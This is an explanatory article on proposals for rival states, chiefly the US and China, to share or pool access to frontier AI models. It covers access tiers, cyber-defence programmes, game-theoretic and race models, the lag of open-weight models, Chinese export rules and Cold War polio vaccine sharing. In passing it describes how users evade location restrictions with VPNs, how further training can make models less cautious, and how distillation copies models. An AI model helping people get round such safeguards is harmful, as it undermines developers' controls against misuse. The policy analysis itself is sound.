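# Shared or pooled access to frontier AI models between rival states

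## What pooled access means and who has access now

Shared or pooled access to frontier AI models is a proposed arrangement in which rival states, above all the United States and China, would let each other use their most capable models or would own and run such models together. The two countries have no such agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, sell filtered access to their models in much of the world, reserve a less restricted version for vetted customers, and offer neither in China. Chinese developers publish nearly all of their models for anyone to download.

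### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that the same model can write software, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry. The developer holds the model as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, predict what comes next and adjust the weights slightly after each error. To answer a user's request, a computer puts it through a long series of calculations with the weights. This takes specialised chips, and serving a whole country takes a great many of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike the chips, the weights can be copied as easily as any other file.

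Most users hold neither. They have hosted access, which means the model stays on computers its owner controls or rents, and users send it requests and receive answers. The owner can filter and record the requests and close the account. The owner can do none of this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run.

Access to models differs from access to chips. A state that buys chips can train its own models and run any weights it can get, for purposes the seller never learns about. A state with hosted access can use one finished system for as long as the provider allows. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it could in principle keep those restrictions while letting a Chinese hospital query an American model. It could also sell China the chips and withhold the model. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President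 Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the heads of China's top laboratories complain openly about having too little computing power. Giving them model weights would not fix that shortage, because running a model for many users also takes chips.

### Degrees of access

A model's owner can give others anything from slight to full access, and much of the disagreement over sharing depends on how much access people have in mind.

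| Degree of access | What the user gains | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | A finished product, such as a software repair | The cost of the work |
| Filtered hosted use | Answers on demand to most questions | Answers that a rival can study and copy from |
| Hosted use with fewer safeguards, for vetted defenders | Help with sensitive work, such as staging attacks on one's own systems | The protection of its filters; it must rely on the user's honesty and its own records |
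| Adapting the model | A version trained further for the user's own tasks | Some control over how the model behaves |
| Holding the weights | Use that nobody can switch off | Every means of watching the use or ending it |
| Joint development | The know-how to build the next model | Its methods, and the sole say over the result |

A rival can benefit from a model's results even if no one decided to share them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of most of the world's servers, into an attack that would give complete control of a machine. Anthropic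 told the maintainers, who fixed the software. A server in Shanghai that installs the update is as safe from those attacks as one in Chicago. But the model's owner decides what to examine, and searching Linux for flaws doesn't make a Chinese bank's in-house software any safer.

The general public has filtered hosted use. Anthropic's public models have safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), because the skill used to find flaws for repair can also be used to find them for attack. The difference between a filtered model and a less filtered one can be small. Fortune (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026, without some of the safeguards. When a Fable user asked about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, Anthropic passed the question to an older model.

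Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Anthropic set ten challenges and ran five attempts at each. The public filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Filters set for defensive work stopped 46, and the model completed the other four. The settings for professional penetration testers stopped none, and the model completed 34. The same model's success rate on these challenges thus rose from zero to about two-thirds through a change that Anthropic can make or reverse whenever it likes. These are the company's own figures from a small test, and every challenge was an operation against a target, so they are weak evidence of how well the defensive setting supports defensive work.

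Adapting a model means training it further, for example on a country's legal code or the fault records of its power grid. The owner can do this on its own machines and keep the new weights there. This is still risky for the owner, because a user who chooses the training examples can make the model less cautious.

Once another state holds a model's weights, the owner can no longer withdraw access. This makes the weights attractive to a user state (one whose government, firms or citizens use a model controlled from elsewhere). They protect it against a cut-off, the ending of access against the user's will by either the owner or the supplier state, under whose law the owner operates. They also free it from the owner's safeguards. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander write that users can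 modify open models without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original controls hard to maintain. The commentary is also one of the few pieces to discuss Chinese access to American models directly.

Joint development goes further still, since a partner who has helped to train one frontier model has learned a good deal about training another.

### Sharing, exchange and pooling

Arrangements that give the same degree of access can differ in who sets the terms. In one-way sharing, the owner sets them. The owner may be generous and may call the arrangement benefit sharing, a broad term for giving other states a share of the products or money a technology yields, or use of the technology itself. But the user has no claim if the owner stops. In reciprocal sharing, each side gives the other access to something. For example, an American laboratory might let Chinese power companies use its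 model while a Chinese laboratory did the same for American power companies. If one side cuts off access, the other can do the same. This gives each side some protection, but not much if one model is far better than the other.

Pooled access gives several states agreed rights to use a model or set of models, under rules that no single member can change at will. By contrast, Anthropic's current terms for cybersecurity users, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), let the company narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In a pool, a body other than the model's owner would have to decide whether a member had broken the rules. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation of companies and public bodies might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this sort, but it did not propose rival states as members.

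### Reasons for sharing with a rival

The idea of an international body that distributes access to frontier AI predates current models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced systems or distribute them. They listed the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Atomic Development Authority, which governments discussed after the Second World War, among its forerunners. They were thinking mainly of poorer societies. They also suggested, more speculatively, that a share in frontier AI could give states a reason to join a system of common rules.

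Between rivals, that idea becomes an offer of trade. A state that wants another to hold back a dangerous line of development has to offer something in return, and the other side may want use of a better model. But the ground a state loses by holding back is hard to recover, while hosted access can be ended at any time, so the value of the offer depends on how well that access is protected against a cut-off.

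Another reason to pool access is that it could ease the race between states. Ho and colleagues observed that governments already hear arguments that regulating AI would hurt national competitiveness. If a state could count on using the best model no matter who built it, it would have one less reason to rush its own and skimp on testing. This would address a state's fear of being left without the best model, but not its wish to be ahead.

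The common-defence argument for pooled access has the most evidence, because rivals run much of the same software and face some of the same criminals. After the May 2026 summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of working with China to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Accidents with AI in a power grid or payment system would also cross borders. MacCarthy and Schonander grant that it might be useful for Chinese institutions to have the latest American models for defensive work. But they would keep the subject, which they call "politically radioactive" after the analyst Paul Triolo, out of talks between the two governments.

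### Reasons against

The first objection in Washington is that the United States would lose its lead. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers there see a "winner-takes-all race". On that view, a state's gains matter only relative to its rival's, so a bargain that makes both safer is still a bad one if it helps the other side catch up. Anthropic similarly called the new cyber capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead".

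Whether sharing would sacrifice the lead depends partly on what China wants. Mehta's colleague Scott Kennedy described a Chinese belief that there are many AI races, and that using AI in factories and robots matters more than building the most general system. If he is right, hosted access would give China much of what it wants and bring it little closer to building a rival frontier model. Remler does not believe this and thinks China has simply fallen behind, without any strategy. His account of Chinese engineers impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" is at least hard to reconcile with indifference to the frontier.

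American companies press the risk of military use harder in public than any other objection. Chinese law can compel a firm to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, as Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues, so a civilian customer may be unable to keep its access from being used for military purposes. The objection is much stronger against the freer access settings than against shared results or filtered use. Because it also concerns who holds the account, better filters answer only part of it.

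A developer can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale but did not accuse Beijing of approving it, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The exclusion of China

Anthropic's terms of service bar use from China and certain other places. RTÉ reported that in September 2025 the company extended the bar to firms more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those places, wherever the firms operate. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those it could affect. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That is true only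 of the ownership test, since OpenAI's ChatGPT was also unavailable inside China.

Anthropic made the change because Chinese companies were reaching its models through subsidiaries abroad. Individuals in China still get around the restrictions with VPNs, services that disguise where a connection comes from. Programmers there are fond of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, even though some call Claude the "anti-China AI". There is no official count of these users. They get the filtered model, and Anthropic may close their accounts when it finds them.

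### Project Glasswing

The freer level of access began on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations. It set aside up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received.

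On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that they are based in more than 15 countries and that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The industries represented now included power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic declined to name the countries, but the Financial Times named fourteen, and IDM repeats its list: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and India. Most are American allies. Business Today (2026) lists Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the organisations. Anthropic did not include any Chinese institutions.

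Demand for access far exceeded supply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for a place, and describes a similar two-tier system at OpenAI. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, which attributes the figure to a survey of only some partners.

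In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Anthropic asks every applicant for proof of identity (a passport for an individual, a business registration for a company) and generally keeps records of what users do with the model.

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
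- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. It requires background checks on staff and allows up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and allows up to 25 users. It covers tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and it is the tier that Glasswing's members joined.

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign bank in effect needs the approval of both. Washington can also restrict access after admission. In June, an export control order had already led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. For Chinese users, the identity checks matter more than the access tiers. A VPN can hide a user's location but cannot supply an acceptable business registration, so users who evade the location restrictions can probably reach only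 the filtered version of Claude.

### The Chinese request for Mythos

China has informally asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. At a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, a representative of a Chinese think tank made the request to Anthropic's delegates, who refused outright. The New York Times broke the story in May 2026, and the Ukrainian outlet Highload retold it in *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos — в Anthropic категорично відмовили*. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, so accounts differ on who refused.

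It was not an official request from the Chinese government, but talks between analysts and business people often serve to gauge the other side's response before diplomats commit themselves. The White House's National Security Council reacted with concern, and some Trump administration officials took the episode as proof that Beijing would use any channel to get access to the best American models. A plainer reading, compatible with theirs, is that the motive was defensive. Analysts at the research firm IDC China had described Mythos as a serious threat to Chinese companies, and anyone who expects attackers to get such a tool would want to try it on their own systems first.

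A smaller request, that Anthropic examine Chinese-made software and send the makers a list of flaws, might have been harder to turn down because it would have kept the model out of Chinese hands. But an American company, subject to American law, would then have known the weak points of Chinese systems before their owners did, and it is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to that.

Refusing access buys time, but perhaps not much. According to Highload, American officials used to put their country's lead at about six months, and some now say nine months or a year. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. China's alternative to joining an arrangement is to build such a model itself. If its developers then published the weights, as they have with nearly all their models so far, anyone,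 including American defenders, could download them the same day.

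## When two rivals gain from sharing a model

Two states can fail to share their models even when both would benefit, because each may expect to gain more by sharing for a while and then breaking the deal when it chooses. No court can make either state keep its word, so the deal lasts only if both have more to lose than to gain by ending it. Game theorists study this with a repeated game, in which the same two players face the same choice repeatedly.

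### The condition for sharing to last

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each let the other country's power companies use their models, and every few months each government decides whether to continue. Each side gains R in every round in which both share. If one side breaks the deal while the other still keeps it, for instance by cutting off access on the day its own new model is ready, it gains T in that round. After that neither side shares, and each gains P per round from what it can do alone.

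The last ingredient is δ, the weight a side puts on the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a gain in the next round counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now, and a gain two rounds away for 0.81 of it. A side that always shares can then expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and a side that breaks the deal now can expect

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Sharing is at least as good as breaking if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

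δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If R = 4, P = 1 and T = 9, the threshold is 5/8, or 0.625. These payoffs, like all the others in this section, are made up to show how the formula behaves. A government with a δ of 0.8 gets 20 from sharing and 13 from breaking, so it shares. At 0.5 it gets 8 from sharing and 10 from breaking, so it breaks.

Each government has to pass this test with its own numbers, and the one with the better model may well have a smaller R. The formula also assumes that the victim notices the breach within one round and never shares again, but a developer that secretly distils the other's model might go undetected for longer. If it collected the 9 twice before anyone noticed, the threshold would rise to about 0.79.

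The formula doesn't include the betrayed side's payoff in the round of the breach, but that payoff matters a great deal for who is willing to start sharing. Two governments that each expect the other to cheat will never share, however patient they are, and neither can do better by changing course alone.

### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each side cares only about its own payoff. Many policymakers in Washington also care about the gap with China. We can account for this by subtracting k times the rival's payoff from each side's own. When k = 0, the rival's gains don't matter, and when k = 1, they hurt a side as much as equal gains of its own help.

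At k = 0.5, a round of sharing is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and a round after the breakdown is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Breaking the deal is still worth 9 if the betrayed side gets 0 in that round, because there is nothing to subtract. The threshold becomes (9 − 2) / (9 − 0.5), or about 0.82. At k = 1 the threshold reaches 1, so no government that discounts the future at all will keep the deal.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco brought this idea into the debate on international cooperation in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff and W its partner's. A k of 1 in his version gives the same threshold as 0.5 in the simpler one. Other theorists held that the main obstacle to cooperation was the fear of being cheated. Grieco replied that a state may turn down a deal even if it is sure the partner will keep it, because the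 partner would gain more from it and might one day be an enemy. He expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies.

Duncan Snidal objected in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the argument works well only for two states that care about almost nothing except the gap between them. With more states, a state's concessions to a partner matter less because the state also gains on everyone else. This helps little here, since the race to build frontier models has two main contestants. But his objection still applies when the two care about more than the gap. At k = 0.5, the deal is harder to sustain but still possible.

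Robert Powell's answer is more useful for AI. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he modelled states that care only about their own welfare but may later use force against each other. If fighting would do them little harm, they behave as if they cared about relative gains, because a rival that pulls ahead could use its advantage against them. If fighting would do them great harm, the same states cooperate. So k depends on what the rival can do with its gains and is not a fixed trait of a government.

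On Powell's account, k should differ from one use of a model to another. It should be low when a Chinese hospital reads scans with an American model, because this gives Beijing little to use against the United States. The polio and smallpox vaccinations on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated also gave neither much to use against the other. For a tool that breaks into networks, k should be high. An agreement can name hospitals as the only users, but a frontier model that reads scans can also write attack software, so a low k depends on filters and checks that work.

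Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, argue that open-weight models weaken the zero-sum view because anyone can download them and their benefits spread across borders. They add that the competition is partly over who uses AI best, not only who trains the strongest model. Both points suggest a lower k. But they also report that American officials worry about Chinese leadership in open models for strategic reasons, which is a concern about relative gains even though the models are available to everyone.

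### Fast progress and promises

If k = 0 but T doubles to 18, with R and P unchanged, the threshold is (18 − 4) / (18 − 1), again about 0.82. A government that doesn't care about its rival's gains but expects to gain twice as much from one breach therefore needs as much patience as one with k = 0.5 and the original T. This matters for diplomacy because friendlier relations would not reduce the gain from a breach.

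Fast progress can raise T, because if each model helps to build the next, a few months alone with the best one may give a lasting lead. The supplier state then has most to gain from a cut-off when a major new model is ready, which is also when the user most wants access. The danger is that T grows faster than the ordinary benefits of sharing. If progress doubled R, P and T together, the threshold would stay at 0.625.

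It can also lower δ, which reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the deal will still matter in the next round. Suppose a government values the next round at 95 per cent of this one if the deal still matters by then, and puts the chance of that at 90 per cent. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If the chance falls to 70 per cent, say because a new kind of model may soon make the shared one worthless, δ drops to about 0.67, below the 0.82 needed when T is 18. Cooperation would be even harder to sustain if both sides expected the race to be decided on a particular date. Neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the last round, so both would cheat in it. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the present.

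A deal is also harder to reach when it would change which side is stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that a state which expects to decline may attack even though both sides would prefer a settlement, because the rising state cannot commit to being generous later. Powell generalised this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where bargains break down if power is about to shift quickly and by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight.

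The same reasoning applies if the United States trades access for Chinese restraint. After two years of holding back, China is further behind, and Washington has less to fear from ending access. Beijing can foresee this and will want something that Washington cannot take back. American officials fear the opposite, that a Chinese laboratory that has studied a model's answers for two years will no longer need access and will abandon the deal. Buyers of foreign nuclear fuel have long faced a version of Beijing's problem.

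Small instalments help with both fears, because neither side gets far ahead in what it has delivered. It also helps if both sides expect the deal to matter for longer. But in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that a long future makes agreements harder to reach even as it makes them easier to enforce, because each side will hold out for better terms if it has to live with them for decades.

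### What race models imply about sharing

The repeated game takes the breakdown payoff as given. Models of technology races describe what happens when the two sides compete, including how much they skimp on safety to win. The best known is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

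When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the laggard can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning this way gives the laggard about s − Δ on average, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore hold back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken (up to the maximum of 1).

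The race model does not include shared access, but sharing could change both the gap between the rivals (Δ) and how bad it is to lose (e). Suppose Δ = 0.4 and e = 1, so that the laggard gets nothing if it loses. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader hands over know-how that halves the gap, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. But if the laggard is also sure of using the winner's model, losing is not as bad. If that lowers e to 0.25, the leader can raise safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

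In this model, the best thing to share is use of the finished system, and the riskiest is the ability to build one. Hosted access comes close to the ideal if the owner can prevent distillation and the user can trust that access will continue. Without that trust, e stays near 1 and sharing achieves nothing. Shared weights and joint development are easier to trust, but they narrow the gap.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race in which a leader and a laggard trade safety against speed. The laggard may gamble on an unsafe system because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how bitter the rivalry is. Keeping the largest possible lead may therefore push a hostile rival towards the worst risks, and transferring some capability to that rival could reduce them.

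A state that uses its rival's model every day also learns how good that model is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about each other's capabilities take more risks. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager re-examined this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), comparing races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owner, or public. They found that a side that learns it is far behind may compete less hard, whereas two sides that learn they are level cut more corners. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guaranteed victory.

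These results come from assumptions, not from evidence about actual races. In all three models somebody wins a prize, whereas AI developers release a new AI model every few months and may continue indefinitely. In the models, safety also only slows developers down, but a laboratory can lose time and customers if its unsafe AI model breaks into other firms' computers.

### What access adds to open models

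Access to a shared model is worth only what it adds to a state's outside option, which is what the state could do without taking part. If an American model would save a Chinese bank 10 million yuan a year in fraud losses and a free model would save it 8 million, access to the American model is worth 2 million yuan a year.

In the repeated game, a better outside option raises P. Increasing P from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.625 to 0.83, because the rivals then lose little if the deal ends. But good substitutes also lower T, the supplier's gain from cutting its rival off. If T falls from 9 to 5 at the same time, the threshold is 0.5. Close substitutes therefore make an arrangement less valuable but may make it easier to keep.

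For most of the world, the main alternative to shared access is an open-weight model, usually a Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and around 7 points, so open models were not catching up on this measure.

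In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

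The comparison doesn't cover the models that China most wants. UK AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. In October, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened again, but they do suggest that access is worth more for cyber defence than for most office work.

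All these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, a four-month lag would be closer to eight. The analysis also notes that testers may overstate the gap by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can worsen their performance.

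A lag in months leaves out other differences that matter to a user state. Nobody can switch off open models, and they often cost less. A long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with either Claude model, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosted access to American models comes with American computing power, which matters especially to China because its laboratories are short of it. For a Chinese power company, American access could therefore be worth more than the four-month lag implies.

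The United States is in a different position because it already gets for free much of what China could offer. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, Perplexity and DoorDash among the American companies that use Chinese open models. It also cites an estimate that such models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Washington therefore has little reason to trade access to American models for access to Chinese models that American firms can already download.

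### Signs that China may close its best models

That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributed this to company strategy, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and others later published theirs. In July, however, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, about limiting foreign access to both open and closed models, including some not yet released. At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them for domestic use.

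Beijing has had good reasons to allow open releases. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these releases win Chinese firms attention, investment and talent, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, because the state already controls online life closely, but he thinks a serious cyber threat to China might end it. In his July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to be secure and controllable.

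On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights and core technology of a large model if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and the largest are at about a fifth of it.
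- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models qualify, among them Kimi K3.
- It is among the world's leading models, which the draft defines as a place in the top ten of a recognised ranking for performance, safety, amount of use or certain other qualities.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak might harm national security, the economy or public safety. This condition could narrow the rule considerably.

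China's draft export rules would not ban open models, though they would prohibit exports of some tools for generating malicious code. They exempt technology that is already public, and *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, says open-source releases will receive licences automatically. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law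 firm Akin, notes that exporters already have to register, although it is unclear which activities count.

Developers have begun to adjust anyway. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber skills of theirs. Alibaba may again have had commercial reasons. The cuts to offensive skills are harder to explain that way, and they make open models less valuable as an outside option in cyber, where the margin already seems largest.

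ChinaTechNews reports that, under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, even models whose weights are controlled. China would then offer roughly what American companies offer now, which is hosted access that the owner or its government can end. Weights that people have already downloaded would keep working, but without new releases they would fall a month further behind each month. American firms that rely on them would have to switch to American models or depend on Chinese hosts, and Beijing could bargain with Washington over access to models that Americans can no longer download.

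## Sharing vaccines from polio to COVID-19

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against polio and then smallpox while preparing for war with each other. In 2020, most of the world's governments, few of them enemies, joined COVAX, a pool for buying COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, it had delivered less than half of what it had promised. Whether governments shared vaccines evidently depended less on friendly relations than on how scarce the vaccine was, who could make it and how badly each government needed it at the time.

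### How Sabin's strains reached the Soviet Union

About one polio infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, and 5 to 10 per cent of those paralysed die because they can no longer breathe. The Soviet Union had 17,000 to 22,000 polio cases a year between 1955 and 1958, according to Smirnova's *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (2023), a history based on Soviet health ministry archives and Sabin's letters. The United States had more in the first half of the 1950s, with 28,500 to 57,200 cases a year.

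By 1955 American doctors had an injected polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk had developed from killed virus. Albert Sabin of the University of Cincinnati was working on an oral vaccine made from live, weakened virus. It cost less, and vaccinated children would pass the weakened virus on and immunise some of the people around them. Sabin could not prove this in the United States, because so many children there had already received Salk's vaccine that a trial could not have separated the effects of the two. Officials also feared that the weakened virus might become dangerous again as it spread, and a faulty batch of Salk's vaccine had already given almost 200 people paralytic polio in 1955. According to Scientific American's *Revealed*, Sabin needed millions of subjects but had only hundreds, including prisoners in Ohio and his own daughters.

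In early 1956, the Soviet Union had a growing polio epidemic and millions of unvaccinated children. It sent three virologists, Mikhail Chumakov, his wife Marina Voroshilova, and Anatoly Smorodintsev, to the United States to study Salk's vaccine. They also visited Sabin, who toured Soviet laboratories that June. Vargha (2018), in *Sabin Saves the Day*, writes that the State Department and the FBI approved of the exchange even though the Defense Department warned that the materials could help in making biological weapons. Smirnova found that Sabin had to report his conversations to the Army and needed the Defense Department's permission to send Chumakov his strains. The US government allowed the transfer despite knowing that the material had a possible military use.

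A strain is a living sample of virus, and a laboratory that has one can grow as much vaccine as its equipment allows. Sabin sent Chumakov enough vaccine for 300,000 children, and Soviet institutes then made tens of millions of doses from his strains. Sharing the strains was like handing over an AI model's weights, because American officials could no longer end the Soviet programme by stopping the shipments.

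### The Soviet trials of 1959 and 1960

Smorodintsev began first, in April 1957, when he got permission to test the vaccine in closed institutions in Leningrad, mainly orphanages, where a virus that turned dangerous would be less likely to spread. He started with 67 children and had vaccinated about 1,200 by July 1958. That month a Belfast virologist, George Dick, wrote to Sabin that one child had become paralysed. Smorodintsev believed the child had brought the virus in from outside, and he told the health ministry that the vaccine was safe. Smirnova suspects the trials might have ended then if the organisers had officially recognised the case.

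In August 1958 Smorodintsev applied to vaccinate 20,000 people, and Chumakov 100,000. Members of the ministry's polio committee worried that the virus might regain its strength, and one neurologist pointed out that the Americans were reluctant to run such a trial themselves. Chumakov and Smorodintsev took personal responsibility for the outcome, and could have lost their freedom as well as their careers if the trials had gone wrong.

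Early that year, government inspectors had found live virus in a batch of the killed vaccine made by Chumakov's institute, and a commission had recommended closing its production lines. He successfully disputed the finding, but officials in the Russian republic's health ministry still distrusted him and tried to block the new trials. Chumakov's son says that his father finally picked up a Kremlin telephone he had no right to use and called Anastas Mikoyan, the member of the Soviet leadership responsible for health. Mikoyan asked whether the vaccine was safe and told him to go ahead. Scientific American reports that others who knew the people involved find this family story believable.

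The trial organisers were supposed to vaccinate 100,000 people, but they reached more than 500,000 in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan in the first four months, and more than two million across several republics by May 1959. In December the health minister ordered vaccination for everyone between two months and 20 years of age.

Published vaccination totals differ. Scientific American gives 10 million children for 1959, and Vargha gives 16.5 million people for the whole field trial. The best figures are probably the 15.2 million people in 1959 and about 77.5 million in 1960 reported in *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961), a paper in the World Health Organization's bulletin. Some people may have received the vaccine in both years, so adding the two figures could count them twice. About 95 per cent took the vaccine in a sweet.

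The same paper compares regions that used Sabin's vaccine with regions that used Salk's. Polio normally rose in late summer, but it did not where children had taken Sabin's live vaccine. Salk's vaccine had made no fundamental difference to the course of the epidemics. But nobody had assigned regions to a vaccine at random, and the data came from the country running the campaign.

### Checking the Soviet results

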